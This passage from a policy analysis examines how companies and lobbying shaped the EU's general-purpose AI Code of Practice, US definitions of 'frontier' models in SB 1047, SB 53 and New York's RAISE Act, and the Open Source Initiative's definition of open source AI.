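Signatories must also look for other risks that meet the Act's definition. For each one, they decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model against that level and hold back the release if the risk is too high. The Code normally requires signatories to let independent outsiders evaluate their models, which partly restores a requirement that Microsoft had not wanted in the Act. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

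The Code's first draft, from November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. The final Code leaves it to the open-ended search for other risks, so a signatory has more freedom to conclude that discrimination doesn't need assessing. This change reduces the work for developers, but the Act's wording could also explain it. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a hiring tool built on a small, old model can also discriminate. The experts could have removed discrimination from the list on that basis alone. Critics can answer that the same article mentions fundamental rights, and that a biased model used by thousands of employers does more widespread harm than a single hiring tool can.

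About a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the Code, mostly through written comments and large online meetings. The developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts leading it. The Commission justified this by saying that the Code was addressed to the developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

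The workshops show unequal access, but it is harder to establish what the companies did with it, partly because they disagreed about the result. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meta then refused to sign the final version, so it evidently did not get all it wanted. OpenAI and Google agreed to sign, though Google still warned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. A company may sign because it shaped the Code to fit its existing practice, or because it prefers a known procedure to negotiating with the Commission alone.

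The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that following it doesn't give a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. JTC 21, which is writing the standards for high-risk systems, therefore has no mandate yet to define systemic risk. If the Commission requests a standard, the companies that took part in drafting the Code will be able to nominate experts through the national standards bodies and argue over the same four risks again.

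## The definition of a frontier model

The EU regulates the most capable AI models as general-purpose models with systemic risk. British officials and American state legislators call much the same models "frontier" models. Companies helped establish this term and have since argued over which models it should cover in law.

### From a research paper to government

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed government oversight of "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable models that might have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. People in the field already used "frontier" loosely for the newest models, and the paper gave the word a regulatory purpose. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others at universities, research institutes and a law firm.

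Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Its aims included identifying good safety practices and sharing knowledge with policymakers (Anthropic, 2023). The Forum defined frontier models as large models that can perform many tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the best one available. The founders presumably meant models at or beyond the state of the art, but a law that used the Forum's wording would be hard to enforce.

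Covering the launch for Fortune, Confino (2023) raised the possibility of weak rules "virtually co-written" by the companies that would benefit from them. An expert quoted in the article thought policymakers, not companies, were responsible for preventing this.

The British government quickly adopted the word "frontier". In September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the next month it published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, cites that document alongside the EU's AI Act and a US executive order, both of which use other terms.

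Company employees therefore helped give "frontier" its regulatory meaning, and their employers publicised the word before most officials used it. But academics and policy institutes were promoting it too, so Britain's choice of term doesn't prove that a company persuaded the government to use it.

### Capability, danger and proxies

The Forum's definition compares models with one another, as the EU does with its "high-impact capabilities". A definition of this kind keeps up with the technology without being amended. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after a rival releases a better one, even though it may no longer count as frontier. A developer starting a long training run also cannot know where the frontier will be when the run ends.

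Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by their danger, which is closer to what the rules are meant to prevent, but somebody must test a model to find out whether it qualifies. If only developers of dangerous models have to test, a developer that never looks for dangerous abilities can claim to have no duties. Testers can also miss an ability that users later discover with better prompts or tools.

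Legislators have mostly relied on a proxy for danger that is easy to measure, usually training compute, as in the EU. Compute is an imperfect proxy, since a small model trained on genetic sequences could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements.

Training cost is a less stable proxy, because computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. That is about 7.2 × 10^17 operations per dollar, so a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If the rent falls to $1, the same run costs about $69 million. A law that applies only to models costing over $100 million to train would cover this model at the first price but not at the second.

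Company revenue is easy to check, but it describes the developer and not the model. It makes more sense as a measure of who can afford to comply.

### The American definitions compared

| Text | Threshold | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | "Dual-use foundation model"; 10^26 operations for reporting | Report training, security and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
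| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, outside audits; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish basic information and report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force |
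| New York RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Safety protocol; incident reports within 72 hours; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Amended before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Due to apply from January 2027 |

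President Biden's executive order used both dangerous capabilities and proxies for them, namely model size and training compute. It defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health, such as designing biological weapons. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* notes that developers of such models had to report to the government. Until officials worked out a better technical test, the reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

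President Trump revoked the order, but California and New York kept its compute threshold. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can be classed as posing systemic risk under EU law without counting as a frontier model in California. Copying is a better explanation for the states' shared figure than a separate lobbying success in each.

### SB 1047 and its amendments

SB 1047's original definition also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later amended the bill to drop that clause and add the cost test.

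Companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill only with amendments, including limits on penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced changes that partly met Anthropic's requests, and he acknowledged the company's proposals. Anthropic's chief executive then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August letter, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also wrote to oppose it. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it.

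This is unusually good evidence of influence, since Anthropic recorded its position before the text changed and the author acknowledged the connection. But Anthropic influenced the duties and their enforcement, not the threshold of 10^26 operations, which stayed the same.

Newsom vetoed the bill and criticised its definition in his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduces in an analysis of SB 53. He warned that small, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, much as opponents of foundation-model rules had argued in Europe. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)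 and TechNet, all trade associations, had made a similar point about small developers. Newsom may not have got the idea from them, because researchers had long pointed out the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

### How the revenue test entered SB 53

Wiener based SB 53 on a report that Newsom commissioned from a working group led by three academics and policy researchers. The committee's July 2025 analysis describes a version that covered any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The committee proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the threshold was $500 million, and developers below it had a few light duties rather than being exempt.

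Other definitions had changed as well:

| Subject | Version of 8 July 2025 | Version of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can update the threshold | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks that count towards catastrophic risk | Those a model carries out or assists | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
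| Theft of a model's parameters | Always a reportable incident | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Assessments of risks from a developer's internal use | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |

The lower casualty figure widened the law, but most of the changes narrowed it. Under the September wording, a model that helps a human hacker shut down a hospital doesn't create a catastrophic risk through its part in the cyberattack, because a person directs the attack. If thieves copy a developer's model, the developer may not have to report the theft until somebody gets hurt, unless another definition of an incident applies.

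The committee stated in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed include the higher revenue figure, the removal of planned outside audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Official records seldom link lobbying to a definition so plainly, though this one does not show which opponent obtained which change.

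The registered opponents of SB 53 were all associations, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and BSA. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, and two allies said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. The associations' letters state a common position and don't show whether their members disagreed. In August, OpenAI separately asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets a state office accept federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's, but not European rules.

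Anthropic was the only leading model developer among the registered supporters. It praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it thought were less likely to build powerful models.

CCIA and its allies opposed the revenue test. They argued that the law "should focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The governor's working group had given the same example and had found such thresholds "generally undesirable". It added that they could cover a huge company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The legislature kept the test anyway, most likely because of the committee's stated wish to spare start-ups, though investors in start-ups also benefited.

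The loss of the Attorney General's power may matter more in the long run. The committee acknowledged that developers may eventually need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. If so, the Department of Technology can recommend a lower threshold in its reports, the first of which is due by January 2027, but companies can lobby the legislature against any change. In the EU, the Commission can lower the threshold itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

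Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to replace much of the text with provisions modelled on California's SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but continued to ask for a federal law. A political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Companies had lobbied for a weaker law, but New York may well have chosen its particular definitions to be consistent with California's.

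### One model and two developers

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in California. The model exceeds the compute threshold in SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, so the company is a "frontier developer" under that law. Whether it has further obligations depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Company with $2 billion | Company with $100 million |
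|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information when releasing the model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | No |
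| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns | Yes | No |

The smaller company could meet the publication duty with a single page giving its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions. The company doesn't have to disclose whether anyone tested whether the model could help with biological weapons.

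The larger company must explain how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it reduces the risk, how it protects the model's parameters and whether it uses outside evaluators. It still sets its own standards, because the law doesn't prescribe a test or an acceptable level of risk. But once the company has published a framework, the state can penalise it for not following that framework. The committee describes the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation as applying to large frontier developers, so enforcement of the smaller company's reporting duties is much weaker.

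A company's revenue includes that of its affiliates, which AGORA's *California SB 53*, a copy of the law's text, defines as companies under common control. The smaller company would therefore take on the heavier duties if a retailer with $3 billion in sales bought it. A minority investment that gave the retailer no control would leave the company's duties unchanged. The model, and what a criminal could do with it, would be the same in all these cases.

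### Does the term favour incumbents?

One criticism of the frontier category is that it draws attention to future catastrophes and away from harms that companies already cause. SB 53 gives this criticism some support. The committee's analysis lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs among the harms that have already occurred, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out nearly all of them. A developer could comply fully with the law while employers used its model to discriminate against thousands of applicants.

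However, the frontier category doesn't prevent a legislature from passing other laws on discrimination or privacy, and some of the dangers it covers are no longer distant. By June 2026 the federal government was trying to protect its computers from attackers who use AI. The complaint is stronger when applied to priorities, since a legislature has limited time and may feel it has dealt with AI once it has passed a frontier law.

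Critics also complain that established companies want rules their rivals can't afford to follow. This complaint gained force in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. A licence application might require a dozen lawyers whether the applicant has 100 employees or 100,000, so the expense would burden the smaller company more.

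SB 53 is a poor example of this strategy, because its heaviest duties apply to incumbents but not to a newcomer with the same model. The equal treatment that the trade associations demanded would have burdened small rivals more than the law that passed. Their reasoning was sound on safety, since DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build a powerful model, but equal treatment would also have benefited their members commercially.

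High thresholds do cover the incumbents, but they may not demand much of them. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as examples. A law like this requires little new work from such companies. It also stops their competitors from saving money by dropping safety practices, which Anthropic called "a level playing field". The public also benefits, because a company can no longer abandon its published framework without giving a reason. But if the definitions and duties follow what leading developers already do, the law gives them little reason to do more.

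### Federal definitions and preemption in 2026

States may lose control of these definitions. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In June, members of Congress from both parties circulated a draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury, another law firm.

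The terms in a preemption law would determine which state protections survive. If Congress overrode state rules on "frontier models" trained with over 10^26 operations, SB 53 would be at risk, but a state law on hiring software would remain in force. If it overrode state rules on "AI systems", both could be preempted. A company might therefore ask for a federal bill that uses a narrow term where it creates duties and a broad one where it removes state duties.

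On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. Fortune (2026) reported that the order set up voluntary vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, national security agencies are to create a framework for evaluating AI-related risks. If the agencies choose which models to vet by testing for dangerous abilities, the order could cover a small model that is very good at breaking into computers, which a compute threshold would miss. But outsiders would find it harder to check which models were covered.

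The administration had considered something stricter. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, raised concerns. Pillsbury also mentions reports that officials edited the order in response to industry concerns.

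These reports make it likely that industry influenced the June order, but they are second-hand and don't identify a change in which models the order covers. Trump also had his own reason to hesitate, since he had said that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. CSIS points to a further cause, rivalry between federal agencies over which would lead the work.

### "Super Intelligence"

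On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers websites, reports, letters and policy documents. The law firm Wiley's briefing *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the order did not change the legal definition.

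*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Trump's order instead applies the term to everything that an existing federal statute defines as AI, in wording close to the OECD's 2019 definition. An agency would therefore have to describe a bank's software for predicting loan defaults as Super Intelligence, and the label does not show whether a model is near the frontier.

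The renaming could still lead to a change in the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The deadline was 28 November, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Wiley expects the work to affect several statutes that use the present definition, including the one that authorises NIST's AI standards. If Congress enacted a definition limited to systems that outperform people, federal AI programmes could stop covering ordinary scoring software. The adviser's draft therefore gives companies a better opportunity to influence the law than the renaming did.

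Some officials have refused to adopt the new term. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models that had reached or come close to superintelligence.

Trump promoted the new term, and there is no good evidence that a company asked for it. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described Trump's attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art six days before he signed the order. Elon Musk and the computer maker Michael Dell used the term publicly after the signing, but this shows only that they accepted it, not that they proposed it.

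Technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after meeting with Trump the same day. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) called it a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Inside the Suits reported that the White House had not posted the text on its website by the evening of 5 October. Because the accord is voluntary, it applies only to the companies that signed it, however capable other developers' models are.

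## How the Open Source Initiative defined open source AI

Since 1998 the Open Source Initiative has maintained the Open Source Definition for software, along with a list of licences that satisfy it. The organisation has no legal power over the term "open source", but many companies check its list before they build on someone else's code. In October 2024 it published a definition of open source AI. Meta rejected the definition because it excludes the company's Llama models. Some open source developers rejected it as too permissive, because it lets a company call a model open source without releasing the training data.

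### The "preferred form" of a trained model

The software definition requires developers to publish source code in the "preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". This stops a company from releasing only the compiled version, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but people can hardly read. Programmers rarely argue about what the preferred form is, because they know which files they edit.

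Nobody writes a trained model's parameters by hand. The best way to change a model depends on the change. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug. Its developer could fine-tune the parameters on a few hundred corrected answers, which takes little computing and doesn't require the original data. But if the error came from an outdated textbook in the training data, the book may have caused other errors that nobody has noticed. To remove its influence thoroughly, the developer would have to delete the book and retrain the model, which takes the data, the code and a great deal of computing.

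While the Open Source Initiative was drafting its definition, Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, thought the participants had settled which freedoms users should have, but not which components users needed to exercise them, according to MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means* (2024).

### What the definition requires

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's AI definition borrows the OECD's definition of an AI system and applies four freedoms from software to it. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. For a machine-learning system, the developer must release:

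- the parameters, under terms the organisation has approved;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an approved licence;
- "data information", detailed enough that a skilled person could "build a substantially equivalent system".

Data information includes a complete description of the training data, covering where it came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how people labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the training data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, even if for a fee. The same requirements apply if a company releases only a model or a set of parameters and calls that open source.

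The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divide training data into four classes. The examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Class of data | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Text under a licence that allows copying | Share it |
| Public | Web pages that anyone can read | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable | A newspaper archive sold to AI companies | Say where to get it |
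| Unshareable | Patients' records | Describe it in detail |

The answers are stricter than the definition. They require developers to share open data, and they count "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. The definition requires only a list of the public data and where to obtain it, so a developer could comply by publishing a link, which may later stop working, instead of a copy.

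The definition also doesn't set a test for when data is unshareable. A hospital that trains a model on its patients' scans has an obvious reason to keep them private. A company that trained on millions of copied videos might also say it can't legally share them. Both can satisfy the definition with a good enough description of the data, although the company may simply want to avoid a lawsuit.

The only sure way to check whether that description would let a skilled person build an equivalent system is to have someone skilled try, which could cost millions of dollars for a large model. The organisation reviews licences and other legal terms, not individual AI systems, so nobody officially verifies a developer's claim to meet the definition.

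### Three models compared

Volunteers working with the organisation applied drafts of the definition to real models. Three of those models differ in instructive ways:

| Requirement | Llama 2 (Meta) | Mixtral (Mistral) | OLMo (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters anyone can download | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete training code | No | No | Yes |
| Data information | No | No | Yes |
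| Meets the definition | No | No | Yes |

Llama fails to meet the definition because of its licence as well as its missing components. According to OODAloop's *Open source AI must reveal its training data per new OSI definition*, the licence restricts commercial use in applications with more than 700 million users. Gizmodo's *What does open source AI actually mean* also reports limits on using Llama to improve other language models and a ban on uses that might cause harm. Even without these restrictions, Llama would fail because it lacks the required information about its training data.

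Mistral released Mixtral's parameters under Apache 2.0, a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves for software. A company can therefore fine-tune Mixtral and build any product on it. But if the model does suspiciously well on a medical exam, the company can't check whether the exam questions were in the training data. Releasing only a model's parameters doesn't make the model open source, even under a licence that would be enough for a program's source code.

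Ai2, a US research institute, releases the data and code for its OLMo model as well as the parameters. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added new facts to OLMo's training data and observed when the model memorised or forgot them. They needed the full dataset and copies of the model from different stages of training, neither of which Meta or Mistral provides.

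The reviewers thought BLOOM, a model built by the BigScience research project, would meet the definition if its developers changed the licence, which restricts certain uses. MIT Technology Review cited an analysis that found licences of this kind on 28% of the models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Supporters of these licences want to keep developers from using models for harm. The definition does not allow such restrictions because it requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose. It leaves safety to governments and other organisations.

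### From closed drafts to public working groups

The Open Source Initiative began its research in 2022 and planned to finish the definition in 2025. Its partners thought that was too slow. According to the organisation's record of the process, they feared that "open source AI" would become a generic term and that EU regulators would define it without consulting developers. The board moved the deadline to October 2024. It also required support from developers, deployers, end users and people affected by AI, as well as examples of existing systems that met the definition.

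Much of the early discussion took place in private. The Open Source Initiative's sponsor brochure, *OSI Sponsor 2024* (2024), describes 75 "drafting members", a closed group of advisers who reviewed drafts before the public saw them. MIT Technology Review reported that Meta, Google and Amazon had representatives in a group of about this size. A participant later wrote on the organisation's forum that they had asked in late 2023 for documentation of the process and people's roles, and been told that transparency was not a priority.

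The process became more open in 2024, with public drafts and regular online meetings. The consultancy Do Big Good ran it and recruited participants from groups that earlier meetings had left out, partly with a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Volunteers formed four working groups, each examining one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, the language model Pythia, or OpenCV, a collection of image-recognition software. Of the 32 members on the organisation's list, six worked for Meta, Google, Intel, Microsoft or Samsung. Two of the Meta employees and one Intel employee were in the Llama 2 group.

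In February 2024 the members voted on which components people needed to use, study, modify and share an AI system. The Open Source Initiative added up the votes and sorted the components into four classes, from "required" to "likely not required". Parameters and training code were "required", while training datasets were only "maybe required". By its own account, the organisation set the cutoff above "maybe" arbitrarily, to try out a definition that didn't require the data. Draft 0.0.6, published in March, therefore listed training datasets as optional.

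Later drafts of the Open Source Initiative's definition required more disclosure about training data, but never the release of the data itself. Draft 0.0.8 introduced the test of whether a skilled person could recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The first release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition* added requirements for lists of public and purchasable data and a "detailed description" of the rest, which version 1.0 changed to a "complete description".

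### The disputed count

In September 2024, a forum participant with the username samj counted the votes on training datasets again and got a different total. The argument appears in *We heard you*, a forum thread the Open Source Initiative had started to collect concerns about the draft.

| Freedom | "Required" votes, official count | samj's recount |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 1 | 6 |
| Study | 13 | 15 |
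| Modify | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 28 |

The difference came from negative votes. Members of the Llama 2 group could vote −1 if they thought a component unnecessary, but members of the other groups could only vote for a component or abstain. When the organisation added the groups' votes together, a −1 from the Llama 2 group could cancel a vote for the component from another group. Staff explained in *We heard you* that they had dropped the negative option after the Llama 2 group because it made voting too complicated. They confirmed samj's analysis and apologised.

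The organisation maintains that the corrected figures leave every component in the same class as before. Samj argued that the figures supported requiring training data, because training datasets had 28 votes, more than the 25 for "training, validation and testing code", which the draft required. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Samj's figures list "training code" separately, with another 13 votes, and the official count may have combined the two.

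Some participants suspected Meta of exploiting the error. According to samj, the company's lawyer voted every time against requiring data. But samj also calculated that Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, had cast 49 negative votes across all components, compared with 43 from everyone else. Zacchiroli, who wanted developers to release their data, replied that the analysis surprised him and that he had consistently voted for training data as necessary for studying and modifying a model. The error increased the effect of Meta's votes, but it did the same for one of Meta's opponents, and there is no evidence that the company caused it.

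Maffulli answered that the process "was not supposed to be democratic" and that the vote had produced a hypothesis to test, not a consensus. Zacchiroli agreed that there was no consensus, and fairly described the choice not to require data as "a political decision" that the organisation was entitled to make. The later FAQ presents the choice as a finding of the working groups, which gives the vote more authority than Maffulli had claimed for it.

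### Testing the draft and gathering support

The organisation next asked whether a definition that didn't require developers to share data would sort existing models sensibly. It wanted to include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and to exclude Llama, Microsoft's Phi and xAI's Grok. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems, but most volunteers couldn't finish because they couldn't find the necessary documents. The team behind the LLM360 project assessed its own models.

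The reviews that reached a conclusion gave the result the organisation had hoped for. Pythia, OLMo, two LLM360 models and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Maffulli noticed that the developers who released their training code had also released their datasets. A rule requiring developers to release their data would therefore have changed few of these results. It would mainly have affected models like Pythia, whose developers wanted to be open but faced legal trouble over the data.

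The final version's supporters at launch included Pythia's developer EleutherAI, the Mozilla Foundation, the software company SUSE, Bloomberg, and the French government's digital directorate. Zacchiroli signed too. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were not on the launch list. Some companies told the Open Source Initiative that the drafting had moved too fast for them to agree on an official position, so a company's absence doesn't show that it objected.

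### Sponsors and the board

Sponsors provide about half of the Open Source Initiative's income. The figures below come from its *A year of tremendous progress* and *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorships | $353,000 | $520,000 | $357,000 |
| Grants | $0 | $249,000 | $50,000 |
| Total revenue | $776,000 | $1,091,000 | $667,000 |
| Surplus or deficit | $90,000 | $56,000 | −$462,000 |

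Large technology companies have sponsored the Open Source Initiative for years. ITPro's *Microsoft joins the Open Source Initiative* lists Google, Facebook (now Meta), GitHub, HPE and IBM as sponsors when Microsoft joined them.

In 2024 companies could also sponsor the work on the AI definition, for between $3,000 and $50,000. The brochure offered sponsors logo placement, publicity and, at the higher prices, speaking slots at meetings about the definition, but no vote or right to approve a draft. A sponsor could use a speaking slot to try to persuade the drafters, but the organisation's records don't show that any sponsor got the text changed this way.

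A dispute over the 2025 board election damaged the organisation's reputation further. According to an account in FOSS Force, about an hour after voting ended, the organisation told all 11 candidates who weren't already on the board to sign its board member agreement within 47 hours or be disqualified. The agreement forbids board members to disagree publicly with decisions the board has made. One candidate, Hensel, saw the organisation's email too late. Two others, Fontana and Kuhn, signed a version they had changed. The organisation excluded all votes for the three from the results it announced.

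The agreement would have barred the new board members from publicly criticising any board decision, including the AI definition. This is evidence that the board limits dissent, but it doesn't show company influence because the account doesn't connect a sponsor with the new deadline. In its annual report, the organisation says part of its legal and professional spending in 2025 went to "rebuild structural trust with our community".

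### Meta's objection

Meta supported the effort to define open source AI in March 2024, while its employees were taking part in the drafting, but rejected the result that October. According to GZERO Media's *What is open source AI anyway*, Meta said that its models were open source and that "there is no single open-source AI definition", because earlier definitions didn't cover the complexity of current models. The company still called the Open Source Initiative a partner and told heise online, in *AI definition*, that it would keep working with the organisation.

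AI differs from software, as the Open Source Initiative argued when it wrote a separate definition for it, but the difference doesn't justify the restrictions in Llama's licence. A rule against serving more than 700 million users would also disqualify an ordinary program from being open source, and nothing about neural networks makes such a rule necessary. Meta has a better case on training data, where the software definition is hard to apply.

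Meta also had commercial reasons to want the label. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has told investors that open source software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to adopt other people's improvements. The label can bring legal benefits, including exemptions in the AI Act. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted an analyst who expected that Meta would never release a model that met the definition, because its rivals could use it for free.

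### Is the training data the source code?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained that industry had co-opted the Open Source Initiative. He objected that its definition allowed training data to stay secret, because he considers that data a neural network's source code. The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) links to similar criticism from Tom Callaway and Julia Ferraioli, both long active in open source software. According to heise online, Ferraioli and others announced they would leave the organisation.

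The argument for requiring training data starts from the definition of open source software, under which a program must be released in the form a programmer would use to change it. A model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, much as a program's behaviour comes from its source code. The parameters are the output of an automatic process, like a compiled file. Without the data, outsiders can fine-tune a model but can't remove what it has already learned or fully explain its faults. On this argument, a model is not open source if its developer withholds the data, however generous the licence.

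The comparison with source code is the weakest step in the argument. The organisation replies that people write source code line by line and can reliably rebuild a program from it. Training is less predictable, and even a model's own developer may struggle to repeat it exactly. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* makes a similar point, that models have no human-written form. Practitioners also often modify models without the original data, and by 2024 a large community of developers was doing so with Llama 2.

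However, the critics' case doesn't depend on the comparison being exact, because the definition promises the freedom to study a system, and fine-tuning doesn't help with that. Fifteen working group members thought people needed the training data to study a model. Negative votes reduced the official count to 13, which was still far higher than the count for any other freedom. A forum participant also pointed to research showing that a developer can hide a backdoor that outsiders can't detect by examining the finished model. The training data might help them find it.

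Privacy is the strongest reason for an exception. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their scans but not to let it publish them. If the definition required all the data, no model trained on such records could be open source, even if the hospital released everything else. With data information, another hospital can prepare its own patients' records in the same way and train a similar model.

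Copyright is a harder case. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that EU law allows developers to train on some copyrighted works but not to redistribute them. The law also differs between countries, so a dataset lawful to publish in one may be unlawful in another. A large collection of web pages will almost certainly contain something its compiler had no right to copy. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI told MIT Technology Review that uncertainty over copyright makes developers wary of being open about their data at all.

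These are good reasons not to publish some datasets, but critics can accept them and still object to calling the models open source. If the law prevents a developer from releasing something users need, the users still don't have it. Developers could call such a model something else, such as "open weight". Zuzanna Warso of the non-profit Open Future also doubted that legal problems were the only reason for withholding data, because good training data gives large companies an advantage they want to keep.

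In its last reply, the organisation warned that a strict rule would confine open source AI to models trained only on open data, which it expected to be a tiny niche. Since then, EleutherAI has published a large open dataset called the Common Pile, and the organisation has welcomed models trained entirely on open data. A strict rule would therefore be easier to meet now than in 2024, though not in medicine. The cost of computing still limits the benefit of open data. Heise online reported that some people argue smaller developers couldn't afford to retrain a large model even if they had the data.

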